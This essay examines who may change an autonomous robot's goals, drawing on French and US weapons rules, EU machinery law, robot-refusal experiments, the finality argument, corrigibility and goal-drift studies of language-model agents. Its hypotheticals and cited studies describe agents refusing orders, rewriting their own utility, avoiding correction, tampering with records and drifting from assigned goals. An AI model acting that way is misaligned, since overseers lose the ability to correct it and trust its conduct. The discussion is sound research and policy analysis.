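A weakness of this method is that a supervisor who has stopped paying attention doesn't interrupt, and so looks the same as one who is satisfied. Regular reports may help. Schermerhorn and Scheutz cite a 2003 study in which people's trust in an automated system better matched its performance when they received updates on its successes and failures.

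A good record on small decisions is also weak evidence about large ones. If the robot has photographed 14 leaks without trouble, the supervisor still knows little about whether it should control the water supply. Designers could keep a separate score for each kind of goal, but no score should allow the robot to adopt a forbidden goal.

### The French rule for weapons

Mistakes about goals are most serious in weapons, and one of the most explicit rules on who may change a robot's goals applies to them. It appears in the French Defence Ministry's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021), by the ministry's Defence Ethics Committee, an 18-member advisory body that includes generals, engineers and a neurologist. The committee's guidelines are not law.

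The opinion distinguishes two kinds of weapon. The first, a *lethal autonomous weapon system*, can change its own rules of operation beyond the framework people have set, especially its rules on attacking targets, and can act without a commander assessing the situation first. The committee wants France never to use, make or export such weapons. It argues that they would break the chain of command, offer no assurance of complying with the laws of war, and violate military ethics. France had already renounced their use in 2019.

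With a *partially autonomous lethal weapon system*, a commander assesses the situation and assigns the weapon tasks such as identifying, intercepting and attacking targets, within limits of time and space. The committee accepts these weapons under conditions, but does not require a person to approve each shot. It cites existing weapons that select and destroy targets without human intervention, within a limited framework, such as the Phalanx gun that defends American warships.

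Five of its guidelines deal with changes during a mission:

- **G5:** Only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress or cancel the mission.
- **G6:** For each mission, the command sets an employment framework consisting of the target, limits in space and time, constraints and rules of engagement. The weapon must never operate without one or be able to leave it unless the chain of command intervenes.
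- **G7:** In an emergency, the chain of command must be alerted and must explicitly approve any new framework.
- **G8:** A weapon may not assign another weapon a mission outside the initial framework without prior approval.
- **G9:** The conditions under which a weapon may keep learning during a mission must be clearly specified.

A weapon may therefore adopt subgoals freely inside its framework but must wait for approval before going outside it, even in an emergency. Waiting sacrifices reaction speed, which the committee lists among the main benefits of these weapons. Without G8, a drone that was forbidden to attack a second site could send another drone to do so.

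The French joint doctrine centre's definitions, which the committee includes in an appendix, require a semi-autonomous weapon system that unintentionally loses contact to keep strictly to the last framework it received. The loss of contact therefore doesn't count as approval to change its goal. The framework may require the system to return or go on standby until contact resumes. The committee also mentions self-destruction as a possible safeguard when communication fails.

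The French Defence Ministry's committee recognizes that human approval has weaknesses. It warns that automation can make soldiers less attentive and lead them to trust the machine blindly. It also says that people must not serve merely as a last resort when the automated functions can't determine what to do. A soldier consulted only in emergencies would have to approve a new framework quickly and with little knowledge of what had happened beforehand.

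The two kinds of weapon are less distinct than the guidelines suggest. The committee concedes that overriding a weapon's specifications could, in exceptional cases, bring a military advantage that a commander would accept. It also says a partially autonomous weapon may carry learning software that can change its own rules, or another weapon's, during a mission. However, it recommends keeping machine learning offline.

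The same software could therefore run in a permitted weapon or a forbidden one. The committee bases the distinction on safeguards, such as technical devices, certification and design features that prevent misuse. An inspector who found code for rewriting rules would still have to check whether anything stopped the new rules from taking the weapon outside its framework.

### When a new subgoal is a new mission

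To apply the guidelines, a weapon or its commander must be able to tell whether a new subgoal still fits the framework. For example, a commander might order a drone to destroy a radar at a named site, inside a square 10 kilometres across, between 6 and 7 a.m.

| What happens | The drone's possible new subgoal | Does it fit the framework? |
|---|---|---|
| A storm blocks the planned route | Approach from the north, inside the square | Yes |
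| A missile launcher is defending the radar | Destroy the launcher first | No, the launcher is a new target |
| The enemy drives the radar 2 km outside the square | Follow it | No, the area has changed |
| Clouds hide the radar until 7:10 | Attack ten minutes late | No, the time has run out |
| Fuel runs low | Return to base | Only if the framework provides for it, since returning abandons the mission |

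Destroying the missile launcher would be an ordinary subgoal on the way to the radar, like the trip to the table for the cola. But under G5 it is also a change of target, which only the chain of command may make. A subgoal can therefore need approval even when the final goal hasn't changed, because it directs force at something the commander has not assessed.

The answer also depends on how the commander words the target. If the order is to destroy "air-defence equipment in the square", the launcher already falls within the framework, and the drone needs no further approval. Floyd and colleagues built an air-combat agent that could switch to a better target. Switching would break G5 if the commander had named a particular aircraft, but it might comply if the order covered any enemy aircraft in the area.

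The appendix calls for strict limits in space and time but gives no figures. A commander could exploit this by ordering a weapon to attack "anything hostile in the region this month". That order has a target, an area and a time limit, but it is so broad that the chain of command would have almost no changes to approve. A rule about who approves changes is therefore effective only if the framework also sets precise limits on the original goal.

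Some changes need more than a commander's approval. Under another guideline, G18, the command may modify an assigned mission, but changing a weapon's *field of employment* requires a regulated technical and operational process. If a drone has passed its tests only against radars in open country, a commander may redirect it from one such radar to another, but may not send it after vehicles in a city just by editing the framework. Under a similar rule for household robots, an owner could send a robot to a different bank, but the manufacturer would have to test it before anyone used it to look after a baby.

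### American policy and the Geneva talks

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) also requires a weapon to stay within limits that people set. Under the directive, testing must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete its attacks within a time frame, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't do so, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. The drone still waiting at 7:10 for the clouds to clear would therefore have to stop or ask its operator.

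The French committee rejects a whole class of weapons, whereas the directive relies on reviews by senior officials. Unless an exemption applies, three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The exemptions include some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against incoming attacks, provided they target equipment and not people.

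A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. This resembles the French process for a new field of employment. So in both countries, one group decides what a weapon may be used for generally, and another decides what it should do on a particular mission.

The directive is vaguer about how closely people must supervise that mission. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association points out that the directive doesn't define that phrase, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticizes the department for missing a chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version. The vagueness is useful because a gun with seconds to stop a missile needs different supervision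 from a drone that circles for hours. But an officer can't tell from the phrase alone whether a particular new target needs approval. The Pentagon's terms were still in dispute in July 2026, and Tan (2026) argued for updating them in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

Countries have not agreed on a common rule either. In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva, where many governments wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and the legal news service Jurist reported that opposition from military powers including the United States and Russia prevented them from authorizing treaty negotiations. They instead assigned a group of experts to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

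Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a critical account of the conference, describes how the text was weakened overnight. At about 2 a.m., the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to the prohibitions and restrictions, and by 3:30 the draft mentioned neither. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the result as a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that it contained no mandate to negotiate. For now, each country decides for itself, within the existing laws of war, who may approve a weapon's new target.

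### Civilian machines that change their own behaviour

The European Union's machinery regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, deals with a similar problem in civilian robots. It includes rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that are designed to work with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must not make them act beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to its corrected text.

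The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions when it assesses the risks. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. For example, an owner could not authorize a robot to carry boiling water faster than its safety limit. Under the French guidelines, by comparison, a commander can approve a new framework during a mission.

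The regulation limits a machine's behaviour but not which goals it may form. A cleaning robot could learn a better order for the rooms or decide to fetch a second cloth, as long as it stayed within its task and its space. If the manufacturer defines the task as "household chores", the definition leaves a great deal of room, as a broad employment framework does. The regulation also requires manufacturers to make it possible to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and to keep these data for a year. These records give investigators some of the information that goal provenance would, but only about safety decisions.

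### Robots that refuse a goal

A robot might also decline a goal that a person gives it. Schermerhorn and Scheutz tested how people react when this happens. Ten students each led a robot on an imaginary planet. The student had to "measure rocks" by finding coloured boxes in a room and solving the two-digit multiplication problems inside. The robot had to find a place with a good signal and transmit the results before the four-minute run ended. Only the robot could detect the signal, and a run with no transmission counted as a failure.

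Each student did three runs with a robot that only followed commands and three with a robot that could also act on its own goals. The robot was simulated, but the students believed they were directing a real one in another room. A person typed in the students' spoken commands so that the students wouldn't confuse a refused command with a misheard one.

The second robot had three goals: obeying commands, finding a signal and transmitting the results. It gave each goal a priority,

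*p* = *i* × *u*

where *i* is the goal's importance, meaning its benefit minus its costs, and *u* is its urgency. Obeying had an importance of 1,800 − 600 = 1,200 and a constant urgency of 0.5, so its priority stayed at 600. Transmitting had an importance of 1,800 − 200 = 1,600, and its urgency rose steadily from 0 to 0.46 over the 240 seconds. After *t* seconds, its priority was 1,600 × 0.46 × *t*/240, or about 3.07*t*, which passes 600 after about 196 seconds.

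From then on, the robot would start transmitting without being asked and could refuse a command that conflicted with this. It could start looking for a signal on its own after 150 seconds. When it refused, it gave a reason, for example that it couldn't stop because it was trying to find a place to transmit.

| Average per student | Robot with its own goals | Robot that only followed commands |
|---|---|---|
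| Successful transmissions, out of three | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Commands given | 54.4 | 79.9 |
| Multiplications completed | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Multiplications correct | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| "Acted like a member of the team" (1 to 9) | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| "Appeared to disobey my commands" (1 to 9) | 4.6 | 4.7 |

The robot with its own goals transmitted far more often and needed fewer commands. The students may also have multiplied more accurately with its help, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Nine of the ten gave it at least one command it refused, yet on average they rated it no more disobedient than the other robot. Schermerhorn and Scheutz conclude that people accept a robot's independent decisions when these serve the team.

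The ratings are weaker evidence for this than they look. The obedient robot scored 4.7 for disobedience although it never disobeyed, so the students may have been rating something else, such as how often the robot frustrated them. The experiment also combined refusing commands with taking the initiative, so a robot that looked for a signal without being asked but stopped when told to might have been just as popular. The robot's priorities always favoured what the mission needed. Schermerhorn and Scheutz planned to test "incompetent autonomy", in which the robot's decisions would harm the team. They also thought people might be less tolerant of disobedience from a robot in the same room.

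Gordon Briggs and Scheutz later proposed how a robot should decide whether to refuse an order, in *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (2015). The robot checks whether it knows how to carry out the order, is able to, and can do so now given its other goals. It also checks whether the speaker's role obliges it to obey and whether obeying would break a norm. In a demonstration, a small humanoid on a table refused to walk forward because it would fall off the edge. When the person promised to catch it, it obeyed. The refusal told the person what the robot was missing and gave them a chance to supply it. Someone could exploit this by making a promise and breaking it.

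Alexandra Coman and Aha use the term *rebel agent* for an agent that can oppose goals or plans that others assign to it, for instance by refusing them or protesting. Such an agent need not be hostile to its operators. An underwater vehicle, for example, might refuse to enter a channel because it has detected mines that its operator doesn't know about. But if it then chose another channel outside its assigned area, it would be giving itself a new mission. Designers can let a robot refuse a goal without letting it replace that goal with its own.

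Under French rules, soldiers may not carry out orders that violate French or international law. The committee doesn't extend this duty to weapons, because it regards a weapon as a thing that can't bear responsibility. It suggests that designers consider how a weapon should notify or query soldiers when a situation doesn't fit its orders. A weapon that detected children near its target could then hold fire and alert its commander, who would still be responsible for deciding what to do next.

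Microsoft proposed a similar restriction for software in September 2026, in a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

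The code is about AI models, but a robot's planner could follow the same rules. If the bank's cash machine were empty, such a robot would come home without the money instead of taking it from somewhere else. Unlike the robot in Schermerhorn and Scheutz's experiment, it would have stopped if the student had told it to with 40 seconds left, and the team might have lost its results. A robot also has to take more care than most software when it abandons a task. A robot carrying a pan of hot oil has to put the pan down before it gives up, so its designers must let it adopt at least that goal without approval.

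## Whether a robot should be able to change its ultimate purpose

Most goals that a supervisor approves, or that a robot refuses, serve a larger purpose. A robot that abandons an errand to put down a pan of hot oil is still working for its owner. If it stopped working for its owner and took up something else, it would have changed its final goal. This possibility raises three separate questions: whether a rational robot would ever choose such a change, whether it could happen anyway, and whether designers should permit it. A robot that would never choose a new final goal may still acquire one through a faulty software update, and designers may want to forbid a change that the robot is able to make.

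The manufacturer of a hospital robot whose final goal is to deliver medicines can change that goal by installing new software. The robot might also change it, since a machine with arms may be able to reach its own computer. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) mentions a humanoid that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code, and a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. Either event could change the robot's later behavior, whether or not the robot intended it.

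### The finality argument

Many writers on advanced AI, including Bostrom and Omohundro, hold that a rational agent would not choose to change its final goal. Totschnig calls their reasoning the *finality argument*. It can be set out in steps:

1. A rational agent has a well-defined final goal.
2. It judges every action, including the action of changing its final goal, by the final goal it has now.
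3. Changing that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it.
4. The agent predicts this correctly and takes the action it judges best.
5. Therefore, it never changes its final goal.

Suppose the hospital robot values each dose it delivers at one unit. If it keeps its goal, it expects to deliver 100 more doses. If it adopted the goal of polishing floors instead, it would deliver only 10, when it happened to pass a ward. It therefore keeps its goal. The robot gives no weight to polished floors in this comparison because it doesn't yet value them.

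Totschnig also gives a shorter version, in which an agent would need a higher-ranking goal to justify changing its final goal, but by definition no such goal exists.

This conclusion inspires both fear and hope. If it is right, an AI with the goal of making paper clips will keep making them however absurd the results, but an AI with the goal of serving humanity will never abandon that goal either.

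People seem to be counterexamples to the argument because they can change their final goals. An activist, for example, may give up a political cause and live for their family instead. Defenders of the argument reply that evolution has left people with a jumble of instincts and social influences. They say the activist never had a truly final goal to change, and that engineers can build a machine more tidily. Totschnig accepts that this probably explains some cases, but not all.

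### Judging the future by present or future goals

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives an early proof that a certain kind of agent will not choose to modify its utility function. The proof assumes that the agent modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues dropped that assumption and found that the result depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

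Let *h*ₖ stand for everything that has happened up to step *k*, *u*₀ for the agent's present utility function and *u*ₖ for the one it will have at step *k*. The agent can score a plan by its present function throughout:

E[*u*₀(*h*₁) + γ*u*₀(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₀(*h*₃) + …]

Or it can score each step by the function it will have at the time:

E[*u*₁(*h*₁) + γ*u*₂(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₃(*h*₃) + …]

Each utility lies between 0 and 1, and γ makes later steps count for less. An agent that uses the lower formula can get the highest possible score by rewriting its utility function to always return 1. Its score is then 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 1,000 if γ is 0.999.

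Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent. Suppose the hospital robot could rewrite its utility function in this way, and that it would then deliver 10 units' worth of medicine instead of 100:

| Kind of agent | How it scores a plan | Keep the goal | Rewrite the goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | By its present goal, expecting its behaviour to change with the goal | 100 | 10 | Keeps the goal |
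| Ignorant | By its present goal, expecting its behaviour to stay the same | 100 | 100 | Might do either |
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have at the time | 100 | 1,000 | Rewrites the goal |

One example of a hedonistic agent is a chess program that types its moves into a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to set its own utility to 1. After that, it has no reason to play well and needs only to make sure that nobody changes its utility function back. The ignorant agent may damage itself by accident, because it doesn't foresee that a modification will affect its later choices.

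Only the realistic agent behaves as the finality argument predicts. An engineer therefore can't assume that a clever robot will protect its goal. The engineer has to design the robot to judge the future by its present goal and to foresee the effects of changing that goal. Everitt and colleagues warn that agents built to maximise their score at each step, as in reinforcement learning, can have an incentive to rewrite their goals.

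The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. It also covers only changes to the utility function, not changes to the information that goes into it. A realistic hospital robot would keep its goal, but if that goal were to maximise the number of recorded deliveries, the robot might still tamper with the scanner that records them.

### What a goal comes to mean

Totschnig mainly objects to the idea that an agent's final goal is independent of its understanding of the world. An agent has to interpret its goal using what it knows, so the goal may come to mean something different to it as it learns more.

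Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, shows how much interpretation even Bostrom's paper-clip example needs. Someone has to decide whether staples count as paper clips, and whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts if it could never hold anything people would call paper. The most important case is an object that looks like an ordinary paper clip but can never clip any paper, because the AI has turned all the paper and people into more such objects. If an object must have some chance of being useful to count as a paper clip, an AI with the goal of making paper clips is much less dangerous.

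The hospital robot might similarly have to decide whether a dose counts as delivered if the patient went home an hour ago, or whether a placebo counts as medicine.

Designers could try to avoid such questions by defining the goal in technical terms. Petersen suggests specifying a paper clip by its alloy, shape and size, but concedes that an AI with a goal this simple might still be dangerous. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on scientific theories, which can turn out to be wrong. The definition of a metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and a second. If a chemist had once defined a goal in terms of phlogiston, a substance that does not exist, that goal would have to be reinterpreted or abandoned today.

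Defenders of the finality argument can answer that an agent that reinterprets its goal still nominally has the same goal. Totschnig thinks this makes no practical difference, and counts such an agent as deciding for itself what its goal is. That seems too strong for small changes. A robot that learns that tomatoes are fruit, and starts sorting them with the apples, has not given itself a new purpose. But the objection weakens the hope that people can predict what an agent will do from the wording of its goal. It matters most for agents that learn about the world in general. Totschnig accepts that a self-driving car that can learn only about road traffic could not reinterpret its goal.

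Petersen is more optimistic about where reinterpretation would lead. He argues that complex goals can't be programmed in full, so an AI would have to learn them. This raises a puzzle that he traces to the philosopher David Hume. If the AI corrects its final goal by some standard, that standard seems to have been its real final goal all along, and if it has no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence, meaning how well the AI's possible goals and its beliefs fit together. Coherence is too formal to be a goal itself, but it can rule some goals out. An AI seeking coherence would consider why its designers wanted paper clips, then what other people want, and might end up reasoning ethically. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at only about 30%, because several plausible claims would all have to be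 true.

### Whether a goal seems worth pursuing

An agent might also fully understand its goal and decide that it isn't worth pursuing. Totschnig argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world would know that a goal is valid only if some value supports it. Such an AI would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid by the values it recognised.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reach a similar view by distinguishing two kinds of intelligence. Instrumental intelligence finds good ways to reach a given goal, like a foot soldier carrying out an order. General intelligence also reconsiders what the problem is, like a general who gives up a battle to win the war. They imagine a powerful machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. In the usual stories about dangerous AI, it can work out that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent,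 or that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think about so much besides the game could not also conclude that some things are more important than winning it.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Häggström replies that the machine could consider that thought but would reject it. If "important" means "leads to more wins", the statement is false. If it means something else, such as "reduces suffering", the machine might agree and still not care. The thought would change the machine's goal only if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them.

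Häggström doubts this combination but doesn't rule it out. He also admits a weakness in his own position. When a biologist asked why the paper-clip AI couldn't recognise a worthier goal and switch to it, Häggström answered that its goal would then have been to maximise paper clips until something worthier came along, not simply to maximise them. But he was assuming that an agent can have a stable final goal, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

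The practical lesson for a robot's designer is that understanding a reason and acting on it are different abilities. The hospital robot may be able to explain why patients' lives matter more than its delivery count, but Müller and Cannon's argument does not show that this explanation will affect its choices. Humans sometimes revise their goals after reflection, but this shows only that some intelligent agents can do so.

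### Goals that an agent gives up anyway

Even an agent that judges everything by its present goal may sometimes serve that goal best by giving it up. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that can read the paper-clip AI's code and whose goal is to preserve ecosystems. It threatens to destroy the paper-clip AI and every paper clip it finds unless the paper-clip AI adopts that goal. If the paper-clip AI complies, the more powerful AI will make and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paper clips. Accepting leads to more paper clips, so the paper-clip AI changes its goal.

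A hospital could make its robot a similar offer. Suppose the hospital will scrap the robot if it refuses a new goal, but will have other machines deliver 200 doses if it accepts. By the robot's present goal, refusing is then worth 0 and accepting is worth 200. The proof by Everitt and colleagues doesn't cover such bargains, because it assumes that the agent's surroundings don't respond when the agent modifies itself.

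Dennis objects to the assumption that the agent predicts and chooses perfectly. No agent has a perfect model of the world, so an agent may change its goal without expecting to. The hospital robot might install an update to improve its navigation, and the update might also overwrite its goal. The robot might not notice, since it would now judge the result by the new goal.

Dennis adds that an imperfect agent may change its goal deliberately. If the hospital robot saves time by accepting any plan worth at least 8 units, a plan worth 10 qualifies even if it includes changing the robot's goal.

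The finality argument still supports a narrower claim. An agent has a strong reason not to change its goal if it has a clear goal, judges the future by that goal, predicts well and has nothing to gain from a bargain. This claim supports few conclusions about the goals of agents that lack one of these features, and a real robot may lack several.

Dennis also disputes Totschnig's view that an agent must be able to change its final goal to be fully autonomous. An AI might have the fixed goal of serving humanity and take up or drop other goals as needed, including making paper clips. Many people would call such a machine fully autonomous, though Totschnig would not. They disagree largely about what "fully autonomous" means. For a designer, it matters more that a robot can be very flexible without being free to change its final goal.

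### Reasons to fix a robot's purpose

The main reason for a fixed purpose is predictability. If a hospital watches the robot make 1,000 deliveries without harming anyone, it has some evidence that the next delivery will be safe, but much less about what the robot would do if it took up surgery. A fixed purpose also protects the people who agreed to be around a robot that delivers medicines. France's rejection of lethal weapons that can change their own rules of operation reflects a similar concern.

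Work on autonomous spacecraft in the 1990s produced an argument for fixing a spacecraft's top-level goals and letting it form the others itself. A spacecraft far from Earth has to form some goals without waiting for its controllers. On this argument, each new goal should be an instance of a more general goal that the spacecraft can't change. For example, a probe with the permanent goal of photographing unusual features could decide to photograph an unpredicted plume of gas, but it couldn't decide to stop taking photographs to save fuel and operate for longer.

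This gives the probe freedom and its controllers some assurance, though how much depends on the general goal. "Photograph unusual features" excludes most of what a probe could do, while "advance science" excludes very little. The probe also has to recognise correctly what counts as an instance of the goal, so Petersen's questions about paper clips apply too.

### Reasons to let a purpose change

If a robot's purpose can never change, any mistake its designers made in specifying it is permanent. Suppose the hospital robot's goal counts every dose the robot hands over, and its designers forgot to require that the dose reach the right patient. If nobody can change the goal, the hospital has to scrap the robot or put up with the errors.

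A robot's owners and their needs can change too. A family might buy a robot to keep a toddler away from the stairs. Ten years later, the child won't need this, and the family might want the robot to care for a grandparent instead. If they sell the robot, the new owners will want it to serve them. If its goal is broad, such as "help the household", new instructions may be enough for some of these changes. But if the original goal names a particular person or task, someone has to replace the goal itself.

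These reasons support letting people revise a robot's purpose much more than they support letting the robot revise it alone. A robot may notice a mistake before anyone else does, but it can report the mistake and leave the decision to the people responsible. Totschnig thinks a general AI may well change its final goal, but warns that nobody could be confident the new goal would include respect for human beings. Petersen's 30% is no basis for a safety policy either. A robot's revision could sometimes be better than its owner's, but people currently have no reliable way to tell when.

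### Corrigibility

A robot's purpose can be one that people may revise but the robot may not. Researchers call a robot *corrigible* if it lets authorised people correct it, including by changing its final goal, and neither resists the correction nor tries to cause it. Everitt and colleagues list corrigibility as an unsolved issue for their realistic agents. The design that stops an agent from rewriting its own goal also gives it a reason to stop its designers from changing that goal.

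The mistake in the hospital robot's goal shows why a robot may have a reason to avoid correction. Suppose the robot expects to hand over 100 doses under its present goal. With the corrected goal, it would hand over only 80, because checking each patient's identity takes time. Judged by its present goal, the correction is a loss of 20 doses, so if the manufacturer installs updates at the charging dock, the robot has a reason to charge somewhere else.

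Designers could add a payment to the robot's score to offset this loss, as they could for a shutdown, but the payment has to be exact:

| Payment | Value of keeping the old goal | Value of accepting the correction | What the robot has reason to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100 | 95 | Avoid the correction |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | Neither avoid it nor seek it |
| 25 | 100 | 105 | Bring the correction about |

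If the robot gets 25 units for being corrected, it might hand medicines to the wrong patients in full view of the staff so that someone would correct it. The right amount also changes over time. Once the robot has only half its deliveries left, it loses 10 units by being corrected, so giving it 20 would be too much. Even with exactly the right amount, the robot has no reason to keep the update system working or to tell anyone if it breaks.

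Another approach is to make deference part of the fixed goal. If the robot's final goal is to do what the hospital wants, a correction tells it more about how to achieve that goal, so it has a reason to welcome the correction. As in the off-switch game, this reason disappears if the robot becomes too sure of what people want. Everitt and colleagues point out that if an agent learns by having its utility function replaced, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns, because the replacement is a loss according to its current function. The agent has no such motive if its utility function stays the same and it learns only what that function requires.

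With this approach, the difficulty lies in specifying the fixed goal. "What the hospital wants" could refer to what the managers, the nurses or the patients want, and they may disagree. If the designers choose the wrong group, the robot will defer to it and may resist any attempt to change that.

The safety rewards proposed in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* would outrank any number of extra doses, but someone still has to define what counts as interfering with a correction. Avoiding the charging dock would have to count if the robot did so to escape an update, but not if the dock were on fire.

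Even a perfectly corrigible robot is only as trustworthy as the people who can correct it. If a thief obtains the password to a hospital's robot, the robot will accept the thief's goal as readily as the manufacturer's. The hospital could require two people to approve any change of purpose, which would make a stolen password harder to misuse but would also delay urgent corrections.

For many current robots, engineers can avoid much of this by changing the goal without involving the robot. They can press the emergency stop, install the new goal and store it where the planning software can't alter it. These measures, including the emergency stop, become less dependable as planners learn more about the machines they run on.

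### Goal drift in software agents

Goals can also change without anyone deciding to change them. *Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time, and *goal robustness* is its ability to keep to that goal under pressure. Researchers have measured both in software agents that run on language models, though not in robots.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated investment fund. Each agent's instructions gave it one goal, either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal, but no direct order to switch. The drift score was the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal without pressure, minus the share it invested that way under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2.

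Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the instructions simply stated a profit goal, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when they stated an emissions goal. Telling the agent that its assigned goal was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

Another test resembled a case in which a subgoal turns into a final goal. The agents had to pursue profit temporarily as a step towards reducing emissions, then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made new investments that departed from its original goal, although in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell all the shares it had bought earlier. The agents generally drifted more by failing to undo old decisions than by making new bad ones.

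Arike and colleagues suspect that the agents were imitating the pattern of their earlier actions. When the researchers replaced those actions with meaningless text, the agents became more likely to stray from their assigned goal as the text grew longer. Filling the same space with one long, repetitive message had much less effect. The researchers call the evidence for imitation only suggestive, because most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant.

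Newer models did better under direct pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment test and found almost no drift over 30 rounds in any model except GPT-4o mini. They then had the other models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had drifted. In a separate test, they let each model pursue profit for 15 rounds and then changed its instructions to make low emissions the goal.

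| Model | After taking over from an agent that had drifted | After its own instructions changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Returned to the assigned goal | Adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning before they act | Usually identified the assigned goal but pursued it poorly | Adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without such reasoning | Continued to drift | Adopted the new goal |
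| Qwen3-235B | Continued to drift | Kept pursuing the old goal |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept pursuing the old goal when it didn't reason first. In a harder version of the takeover test, in which the goal had changed partway through, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered.

The takeover result matters for robots that hand work to each other. If one hospital robot has started skipping identity checks, another that continues from its log may skip them too. The results for changed instructions matter for corrigibility, because an authorised person had revised the goal and some agents carried on as before. Menon and colleagues say the models may not have noticed the change, or may have chosen to follow the earlier context, so the results don't show that they were protecting the old goal.

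Drift can also be for the better. In a second simulation, Menon and colleagues told agents to put insured patients first in an emergency room, but the agents faced pressure to treat the sickest first. Many people would prefer the second priority, yet an agent that adopted it scored as having drifted, because the score doesn't measure whether the original instructions were good.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), agents had to write software while obeying a constraint in their instructions. They were much more likely to violate the constraint when it conflicted with some values than with others. This probably depended on how well the constraint matched the values the agent had learned in training, how much pressure the agent was under and how much context had built up. A robot's behaviour may therefore depend on preferences that its owner never gave it.

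None of these experiments shows an agent changing its final goal in the sense of the finality argument. The goals were instructions in a prompt, and Arike and colleagues say they did not test goals that a model acquires in training. Imitating earlier actions is different from weighing two goals and choosing between them. The results support Dennis's point that real agents are not perfect reasoners, and they show that an agent can stop serving its assigned goal without making such a choice. How often robots do this is unknown. The simulations offered only two opposing goals, and their models are older than those that now plan robots' actions.

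Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also resist correction. A buyer would therefore need to test both whether a robot keeps its goal when a passer-by argues against it and whether it gives the goal up when an authorised person replaces it. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), current military testing has no criterion for whether an agent maintains its goal, and the measures researchers have proposed are still early and not standardised.
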